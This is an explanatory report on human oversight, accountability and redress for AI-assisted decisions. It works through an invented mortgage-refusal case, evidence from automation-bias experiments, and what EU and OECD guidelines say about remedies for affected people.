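# Human oversight, accountability and redress in AI governance

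## What oversight, accountability and redress mean

Laws and guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) ask for human oversight, accountability and redress from organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, employers use it to sort job candidates, and public agencies use it to work out who qualifies for benefits. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can question, override or stop it. Accountability means that a person or organisation must explain its conduct to a body that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Redress, also called remedy, means putting right a harm to a person or group through correction, compensation, an apology or a change that prevents the harm from happening again.

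Policy documents tend not to distinguish between oversight, accountability and redress, although an organisation can provide any one of them without the other two. Chatham House, a London policy institute, found that "accountability" in AI principles often refers to impact assessments, audit or oversight, and that many sets of principles make no provision for remedy.

In an invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a mortgage to buy a house. The bank runs her application through a scoring system bought from a software company, and the system wrongly rates her as a bad risk. A bank employee looks at the rating and confirms the refusal. The seller of the house will not wait, and she loses it.

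In AI regulation, the software company is called the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The employee is the overseer, the person whose job is to supervise the system or review its outputs. The applicant is the affected person, a term that covers anyone who is the subject of an AI-assisted decision or is harmed by a system, whether or not they use it. The employee showed automation bias if they had reason to doubt the rating but accepted it because it came from the computer.

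### Human oversight

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Under this definition, a clerk who can see a system's scores but cannot change them is not an overseer. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, the category with the Act's strictest duties for permitted uses.

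The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision cycle. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive. A public official checks each proposal against the family's circumstances and sets the final amount. The bank employee in the mortgage case has the same role.

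With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Uber's self-driving test car worked this way, with a safety driver at the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. In March 2018 the car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone.

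A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system, considering its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects. For example, a head of lending who ruled that the scoring system may sort mortgage applications but may never refuse one would be in command in this sense, even without reviewing any applications personally.

Definitions of the middle category, human on the loop, vary. The European Commission included intervention during the system's design. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on the computational and legal sides of these arrangements, describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. In AESIA's definition, the system acts first and a person can reverse the action afterwards. The applicant's refusal would then take effect at once, and a reversal a week after the house was sold would help her little. AESIA advises against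 this arrangement for high-risk systems because the effects may be hard to undo. It usually recommends a human in the loop for those systems, even when the volume of decisions is high. The Commission was less keen on this, remarking that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared the contemporary idea of accountability to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the institutions of the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether an official or agency was accountable at all. His definition requires an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, which can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain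 and defend what it did. The forum can question the actor and reach a verdict, which may have consequences for the actor.

Suppose a financial regulator demands to know why the bank refused the applicant. The bank has to produce her rating and the employee's reasons. The regulator can then ask whether anyone checked the rating, and reject a poor answer. Finally, it makes a finding, which may lead to an order or a fine. If any of these steps is missing, the bank is not giving account. A bank that publishes statistics on its refusals is transparent, and Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability, but publication alone does not subject the bank to anyone's scrutiny.

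Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the last step, consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens argues that without at least the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen (independent officials who investigate complaints) often have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later book chapter, describes the same sequence of reason-giving, questioning and consequences as the usual way to break down accountability.

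Identifying the actor can be harder than identifying the forum. Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens finds judging individuals the most morally adequate. Treating the organisation as a single actor is far easier for the applicant, though, because she need not find out whether the employee or the manager who set the employee's targets made the decisive mistake. That approach does not settle how to divide the blame between the bank and the software company, which are separate organisations.

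Bovens's definition of accountability requires only an actor, a forum and an obligation, so it applies to a private bank with no minister above it, even though he had public bodies in mind. Anyone who says the bank is accountable should therefore be able to name the body it must answer to and the source of that obligation.

Responsibility is a looser idea than accountability and attaches to a role or task. AESIA places final responsibility for an AI system's actions on people at the provider and at the organisation using it, but this does not establish to whom they must explain themselves. The two ideas are easy to confuse in translation because, as Bovens notes, French, German, Spanish and Dutch have no separate words for them.

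Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. It often comes at the end of an accountability process, since a court is a forum and an award of damages is a consequence. But a bank can also settle a claim by paying compensation without explaining what it did.

An audit examines a system or organisation against a standard. Bovens counts auditors among the forums, and accepts that an actor may take on the obligation to give account voluntarily, including through a voluntary audit. But a company that commissions an audit, files the report away and hears no more about it has faced neither debate nor judgement. Audits also tend to assess a system as a whole, so an auditor might find the scoring system's overall error rate acceptable without ever examining the applicant's file.

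### Redress

Human rights law has a developed vocabulary for putting harm right. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) names five forms of reparation. The Assembly wrote the principles for victims of gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war, and they create no new legal obligations. The five categories also fit ordinary harms, such as a refused mortgage, well enough.

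| Form | What it covers | In the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | A return to the situation before the harm | The bank corrects the rating and offers the loan on the original terms |
| Compensation | Payment for economically assessable damage, including lost opportunities and legal costs | The bank pays the extra cost of a comparable house and her wasted fees |
| Rehabilitation | Medical and psychological care, legal and social services | She receives professional help in dealing with the aftermath of the refusal |
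| Satisfaction | Disclosure of the truth, apology, official declarations, sanctions on those liable | The bank admits in writing that the rating was wrong, and apologises |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Changes in institutions, conduct or law that prevent a recurrence | The bank repairs its scoring and review procedures |

Restitution, the obvious remedy, can only be partial here because the bank can correct the rating but someone else owns the house. Most of what could still help her is compensation. The UN General Assembly expressly includes lost opportunities among the harms to be compensated, but its examples are employment, education and social benefits, so she would have to argue that a lost house purchase also counts.

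The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, apply a similar list to harms by companies and describe three routes to these remedies. The first is the organisation's own complaints process, which affected people can use directly and which can deal with a problem early. Its weakness is that the bank may be judging itself, and the Guiding Principles add that companies should not use such a process to block access to other routes. The second route is through regulators, ombudsmen and other public bodies outside the courts. The third is the courts, which the Guiding Principles place at the core of access to remedy.

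The choice of who decides a claim does not determine what the claimant gets. Chatham House describes a case similar to the invented one, which Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided in March 2018. A credit institution had refused someone credit based on statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, first language, age and area of residence, when it should have looked at the applicant's own credit behaviour. The tribunal found discrimination and prohibited the institution from using the method. In the General Assembly's terms, this prohibition is a guarantee of non-repetition. It protects later applicants but does not by itself give the person who was refused a loan or any money.

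### How the three come apart

The mortgage case, as described, includes oversight but not accountability or redress. An employee reviewed the rating, but the applicant received no explanation or compensation as a result.

Accountability can exist where nobody oversees individual decisions. In February 2020 the district court of The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a program that predicted which social security claimants were likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. Chatham House reports that the court found the legislation behind SyRI incompatible with the right to respect for private life. The court held the government accountable for that legislation, whether or not an official checked each risk score.

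Accountability can also exist without redress for the person who suffered the harm. If the regulator fines the bank and the money goes to the state, the bank has given account and been penalised for its conduct, but the applicant is no better off financially. The fine is arguably redress of a sort, because the General Assembly lists sanctions against those liable as a kind of satisfaction, so the two ideas overlap here.

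Redress can occur without accountability, though this is less familiar. The bank might send the applicant a goodwill payment and refuse to discuss what happened. States can also provide redress when nobody has been held to account. The UN General Assembly counts a person as a victim whether or not anyone has identified the perpetrator, and urges states to set up reparation programmes for cases where the liable party cannot or will not pay. Redress does not depend on oversight either. A bank could program its system to correct a rating and refund any charges whenever a credit register amends an entry, with no employee involved.

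### Rules before and after harm

Preventive rules apply before harm occurs and include duties to test a system, document it and provide for oversight. Remedial rules apply after harm and determine what the affected person can obtain. The AI Act's oversight duty is preventive, because under Article 14 oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission treated oversight as partly interchangeable with other preventive measures, so a system that people can oversee less needs more testing and stricter governance. More testing might have prevented the applicant's wrong rating, but once she has received it and lost the house, only a remedial rule can help her.

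Prevention and remedy differ in when a rule applies, but some measures serve both. A second employee who reopens the refusal after a complaint is carrying out oversight as part of a remedy. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective but observes that officials who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies in advance. Guarantees of non-repetition respond to past harm by seeking to prevent its recurrence. Prevention still cannot replace remedy because, as the United Nations working group on business and human rights said in 2017, remedies should be effective, "lest rights mean little in practice".

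### Six questions for a redress rule

A rule can promise redress and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do next. A complete one answers six questions:

1. Who may claim?
2. Against whom?
3. Before which body?
4. On what proof?
5. By when?
6. For what remedy?

This test was written for this report. It adapts the questions Bovens asks about any accountability arrangement, including who must give account and to whom. The points about victims, time limits and forms of reparation come from the UN General Assembly. The United Nations Guiding Principles are the source of the requirement that complainants know the procedure, the possible outcomes and roughly how long each stage will take.

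The applicant can presumably claim, and perhaps so can the partner who was going to live in the house with her, or everyone the system wrongly rated. The General Assembly encourages procedures for groups, and Chatham House gives a reason why AI makes them more pressing: individual complaint systems cope better with serious harm to a few people than with harm spread over many. The possible defendants are the bank, the software company and, in theory, the employee. The body hearing the claim could be any of those on the three routes, provided it has the power to order what she needs.

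A right to redress can be hard to use if the rule that grants it demands too much proof. The rule might require a rejected loan applicant to show that the rating was wrong, that the employee failed to check it, or that a careful employee would have approved the loan. Each is harder to prove than the one before, and the bank and the software company hold the evidence. Chatham House says a complainant may need information about how the system's makers designed and tested it, how it worked in the particular case, and what part human decision-making or oversight played.

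The starting point of the time limit matters as well as its length. If a one-year limit starts on the day of the refusal, it has already run out for an applicant who learns only a year later that a machine scored her. Deadlines should bind the other side too, because an answer before the seller lost patience would have saved the purchase. The remedy has to specify whether she can recover only her wasted fees or also the difference between the house she lost and the one she can now afford.

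## Does a human overseer make anyone accountable?

Policies on human oversight tend to treat the overseer as the person who will answer for what an AI system does. In the mortgage case, that would be the bank employee who confirmed the refusal. The argument that oversight produces accountability has four steps:

1. An identifiable person oversees the system.
2. That person can understand its output and change the outcome.
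3. That person, or their organisation, must explain the outcome to a body that can judge it.
4. Consequences follow, including repair for the affected person.

Explanation and consequences sometimes come about without any overseer, as the SyRI judgment showed. So anyone arguing that an overseer creates accountability needs to show that having one makes explanation and repair more likely.

### Where the argument comes from

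In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour if that person could predict and control it. Machines that learn from experience can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have foreseen, and Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unfair. In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for some of the harm they caused.

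Keeping a person in control of the machine seems like a way to close this gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two conditions for "meaningful human control" that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. The tracing condition requires the behaviour to lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it, so that others can hold that person responsible.

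Suppose the bank wants to refuse only people who are unlikely to repay. If its scoring system marks applicants down for living on a particular street, regardless of their finances, the system is not tracking the bank's reasons. If nobody at the bank or the software company knows that the street affects the score, tracing fails as well. The person who satisfies the tracing condition could be the engineer who chose the data or the manager who bought the system, rather than the employee who reviews applications. An oversight rule that covers only the employee leaves out both the engineer and the manager.

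*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal analysis of the EU AI Act, examines the link between oversight and liability. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot order it to pay anyone. Oversight puts the system under the control of people or organisations that can be held liable. In the paper's example, trained clinicians at a hospital review and confirm a system's diagnoses, and so remain accountable for decisions that affect patients. The paper presents this as an aspiration behind oversight rules, and concludes that the AI Act only partly fulfils it.

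### What policies ask of the overseer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines how governments have turned human oversight into rules. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

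Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Read literally, such a restriction doesn't apply if a person takes any part in the decision. An organisation could escape it by employing a clerk who approves every output, and Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to do so.

Fourteen documents emphasised human discretion, meaning that officials must be free to override the algorithm. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None defined the term precisely, but Green found three recurring elements: the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on its advice.

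An organisation can satisfy the first step of the argument, which requires an identifiable person, with an ordinary staff record. The bank can presumably look up who confirmed the mortgage refusal, but the applicant can find out only if the bank tells her. Even then, she would not know from the name whether that person had any real control.

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar at the Universidad Central del Este, proposed a test for this in October 2026. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) gives her four conditions of effective control:

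- access to relevant information
- functional understanding
- a real possibility of contradiction
- effective power to intervene

In the mortgage case, an employee who sees the rating but not the applicant's income lacks relevant information. One who does not know what the rating predicts lacks functional understanding. If the bank expects sixty reviews a day and questions every departure from the rating, the employee has little real possibility of contradicting it. If the refusal letter goes out before the review, the employee has no effective power to intervene.

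Silva Urdaneta also asks whether the employee used whatever control they had. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on that separate question.

### What happens when the system is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

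| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were qualified, could see the image for themselves and were free to disagree with the suggestion. Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures show how radiologists respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice and may not carry over to a working product. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the table cannot show how the radiologists would have done alone.

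A newer British experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), included that comparison. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often when they used the tool.

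The AI's false alarms had a different effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% without the AI's help to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, the researchers think human readers may dismiss false alarms. These percentages do not describe ordinary screening, because the sample was small and the researchers had picked the 60 cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them.

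I would not take this result as encouraging for the mortgage applicant, whose bad rating was a false alarm. A prompt on a mammogram marks a spot that the reader can examine, but a credit rating may give the employee nothing to check.

 

Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it overstated how suspicious an image was. In a separate Milan study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

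### Hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to spot than a missed tumour because it may not show in any single file. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race.

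Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. They followed the advice whether it matched common racial stereotypes or reversed them, and hiring experience made no difference. Because the candidates were about equally good, an employer checking one shortlist would have found qualified people and no obvious mistake, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared many choices.

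*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

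Some professionals decided alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users followed its recommendations as often as the other group followed the fair AI's.

Professionals who decided alone had tended to favour women. This gender gap disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They often disagreed with the AI, but their disagreements did not cancel out its bias.

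A bank that measured oversight by how often employees overrule the system would therefore learn little about whether they do so in the right cases. Green makes a similar point about American judges. They often depart from risk-scoring tools, but in several places they did so mainly to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

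Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. Green cites studies in which explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust the advice more, even when it was wrong. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants saw how much each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had contributed to an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Oversight can still be useful, because a person and a system together can do better than the person alone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. In practice, loan officers might do better than these experiments suggest if they have years of local knowledge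 and time to telephone applicants, or worse if they have already reviewed dozens of files that day.

An organisation therefore has to show that the overseer can understand and change the outcome, which is the second step of the argument. Permission to override the system is not enough to show this.

### Who has to explain the outcome

Even an attentive overseer may not owe the affected person an explanation. In follow-up interviews, 13 of Gaudeul and colleagues' participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An applicant who managed to reach such an employee would probably hear the bank's position.

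Oversight can still help by leaving evidence. A log might show that the employee had the file open for twenty seconds and never looked at the applicant's income. Silva Urdaneta treats this traceability as a source of proof and keeps it separate from her four conditions of control, because recording a rushed review does not give the reviewer more time. The log becomes part of an accountability process only if a regulator, court or other forum can demand it.

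It may also be unclear which organisation should do the explaining. Under the AI Act, the provider identifies the oversight measures, the deployer puts them into practice, and individual employees carry them out. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this division can misplace accountability because the provider makes many important choices without knowing how the deployer will use the system. For example, a bank might want its employees to form their own view of an application before they see the rating, but the provider may have designed the screen to show the rating first. The employee is then accountable for judging the application independently, even though the software makes that difficult.

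This is close to Green's second objection to oversight policies, which is that they make flawed algorithms look safe and move accountability from the leaders who adopt the algorithms to the staff who operate them. His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

Green's example of false reassurance is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court acknowledged the tool's flaws but relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld the defendant's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a tool that never changes a sentence has no purpose, and one that does raises the concerns that judicial discretion was supposed to settle.

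### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

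Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The police chief also blamed them on national television, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and noted that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

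The officers had made mistakes, and Green agrees that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces. In Green's view, those leaders and the companies were more responsible than the detective.

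An overseer can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone. Uber's safety driver, for example, was looking at her phone. The term applies when blaming the overseer ends the inquiry before anyone asks who designed the job, set the workload or decided that one inattentive person would be an adequate safeguard.

Some philosophers would say that an overseer without real control is not morally responsible. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, includes a summary of work by Sarah Sterz and others on this point. Sterz and her co-authors hold that an overseer is effective only if they have enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that being effective in this sense amounts to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation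 that denies its overseers knowledge or power cannot fairly pass moral responsibility to them.

Employers and courts can still blame human overseers. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law journal's online publication, warns that a legal duty to oversee a system may turn ordinary human limits into breaches of the law. Overseers face blame for ignoring the data if they override the AI before a tragedy, and for enforcing bias if they follow a discriminatory AI. The article calls a person in this position a "liability sponge". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* also urges lawmakers not to scapegoat people for failures that were often outside their control.

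### The case for better-designed oversight

Defenders of oversight accept much of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They treat this as a reason to design the job properly, with trained staff, enough time, suitable tools and clearly assigned duties.

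They also spread the work across several people. Real-time oversight means checking and correcting individual outputs. Systemic oversight means looking for problems across many cases and changing the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. At the bank, the employee would review each application, an analyst would examine a month of refusals for signs of discrimination, and a compliance officer could order changes to the scoring system. The analyst might find the pattern that Wilson and colleagues' participants could not see from a single shortlist.

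Some evidence suggests that the design of human oversight affects how well it works. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Green cites research in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

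Radiologists give similar advice from practice. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and to write a line each time they and the AI disagree. He compares the British mammography results with another study from the same month, in which AI help raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Whether this kind of tool helps or misleads depends partly on who uses it and how.

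Green doubts that design and training can fix the problem entirely. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask those staff to judge when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that oversight can weaken over time, because the system takes over the work people need to practise to stay expert. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

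Gaube and colleagues disagree with Green less than it first appears. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. That definition excludes much of what Gaube and colleagues recommend, such as monitoring results over time and changing the system. Both also want evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and Green would not let a public agency rely on human oversight without such evidence.

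Evidence about human oversight has to cover more than the number of corrections. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often and why reviewers correct the system, how much time they spend, and what training and authority they have, as well as examining individual cases closely. An organisation could also insert known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. *READY or Not* treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

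Green goes further and proposes "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show that any planned human oversight works. It would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

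His proposal gives the agency's leaders a forum to answer to, which assigning a human overseer does not. But it is a preventive rule and offers nothing to someone an approved algorithm has already harmed.

### Why an overseer who takes the blame cannot put things right

It is easy to name an overseer, and good design can give that person real control in some settings. Neither guarantees the other two steps of the argument, which are explanation to a body that can judge and consequences that include repair. Those steps depend on someone outside the overseer's role having the power to demand answers and order a remedy.

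The overseer cannot be that body, because they work for the bank and took part in the refusal. In Bovens's terms, they are part of the actor whose conduct is in question. Their manager can call them to account, but the applicant might never learn the result.

The employee can also do little to repair the harm. They may be able to prevent it before the refusal goes out, and afterwards they could perhaps correct the rating. But they have no authority to compensate the applicant from the bank's funds or to change the software company's product, and few employees could pay for a lost house themselves. Punishing the employee may give the applicant some satisfaction, but in Detroit, disciplining the detective did not in itself compensate the man the police had arrested.

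Proving that the overseer failed may not be enough to win compensation from anyone else. Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spanish and French law, argues that poor oversight does not establish liability by itself, and that the claimant must also show that it caused the harm or, in some cases, deprived her of a chance of a better result. An employee's lack of control does not automatically make the bank or the software company liable either. To decide who owes the applicant a remedy, a court would have to work out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

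## What the main AI guidelines say about redress

The overseer cannot compensate the mortgage applicant, so someone else has to. A bank deciding what it owes her may look first at guidelines on responsible AI, which companies often adopt before any law requires them to. Seven prominent guidelines, published between 2019 and 2026, all include some way for people to object or report a problem. None binds the bank, and some cover many more of the steps to a remedy than others.

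### The EU guidelines of 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel with members from companies, universities and civil society. The group presented its guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, lists seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, and the last is accountability, which has adequate and accessible redress as its final item.

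The full guidelines also deal with redress earlier, under the principle of fairness. There the group wrote that people must be able to contest decisions made by AI systems and by the humans operating them, and to seek effective redress. For that to work, people must be able to identify the entity accountable for the decision, and the organisation must be able to explain how it reached that decision.

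The expert group's principle on redress is better than critics of AI guidelines tend to acknowledge. Chatham House found that many sets of principles don't provide for remedy, but the expert group's does, and it covers human decisions too. Unlike the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions that Green examined, this principle would let an applicant contest a refusal whether a system or an employee made it.

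The principle does not specify whom the applicant should contest the decision with. The accountable entity could be the bank, which refused her, or the software company, whose system got the rating wrong. The bank could arguably satisfy the principle by putting its own name on the refusal letter, and the applicant might never hear of the software company.

The group calls for stricter testing and governance where human oversight is weaker, but it does not call for stronger redress. If the bank removed the employee and let the system refuse applicants by itself, it would have to test the system more strictly, but the group did not ask it to offer those applicants a quicker or fuller remedy. On a generous reading, "governance" could include a complaints procedure.

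The group gave redress three sentences at the end of its text on accountability. It said that organisations should plan accessible mechanisms that ensure adequate redress when an "unjust adverse impact" occurs, that knowing redress is possible is key to trust, and that vulnerable people and groups need particular attention. The group did not explain what would make redress adequate, and it justified redress by the need for public trust in AI, which is a weaker basis for a claim than the harm itself.

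The group was not trying to write a law, though, and it assumed that existing legal rights and duties would continue to apply. The applicant therefore keeps the right to go to court, even though courts are not mentioned. But in practice, a manager who designed the bank's complaints process from these three sentences would still have to decide who may complain, who hears the complaint and what remedies that person can grant.

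### One question in the 2020 checklist

In July 2020 the group turned its requirements into a checklist for organisations. More than 350 stakeholders had helped pilot an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

The pilot version had a separate heading for redress, with two questions about whether the organisation had redress mechanisms and whether it told users and third parties about them. In the final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI dropped the heading and kept a single question, the last of eight main ones under accountability. It asks whether the organisation has put "redress by design" mechanisms in place for applications that can adversely affect individuals. The final version no longer asks whether people are told about these mechanisms, so a bank could answer yes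 even if its customers did not know they existed.

Redress by design means planning, during a system's development, the backup systems and alternative procedures that will detect, audit and correct wrong decisions. The glossary applies the term to wrong decisions by "a perfectly functioning system". The idea is useful because a scoring system can harm people without malfunctioning. If a bank's system refuses 2,000 applicants in a year and 3% of them would have repaid, 60 people have been wrongly refused, even though the system may be performing exactly as the software company promised. If the bank offered redress only for malfunctions, none of those 60 people would be eligible.

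The group also lowered the threshold for redress. In 2019 the impact had to be both unjust and adverse, but in 2020 one passage refers to "unjust or adverse" impacts and another only to adverse ones. An honest statistical error might have an adverse impact without being unjust, so the newer wording suits the 60 people better.

However, the definition covers correction but not compensation, and a corrected rating would come too late for the mortgage applicant. The group also asked whether affected people, workers and suppliers can report risks or biases, and whether the organisation revises its risk management in response. Such a report might improve the system for later applicants, but the group did not ask what happens to the case of the person who made it.

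Organisations use the checklist to assess themselves and may choose the items they consider relevant. They do not have to show anyone their answers, so completing the checklist does not make the bank accountable in Bovens's sense.

### Information for a challenge

To contest a decision, a person has to know that an AI system played a part in it and have some idea why it went against them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covered both points in its AI principles of May 2019, under which organisations should give people plain information about the factors and logic behind a result, so that anyone adversely affected can challenge it.

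The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. Under the new wording, reproduced by LexBlog (a network of legal blogs), organisations should provide information that enables people to "challenge" an AI system's output. The requirement to use plain language has moved to a neighbouring clause about understanding the output, where it applies only when feasible and useful.

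The change from "outcome" to "output" could matter. In the mortgage case, the system's output is the rating and the outcome is the refusal. On a strict reading, the 2024 text helps the applicant dispute the rating but not the bank's decision based on it. The drafters may not have intended this, since "output" also suits the text and images that generative systems produce.

Both versions have a gap. The OECD wants people to know when they are interacting with an AI system, but the applicant interacts only with the bank, which uses the system. Unless someone tells her about the rating, she has no reason to ask for information about it.

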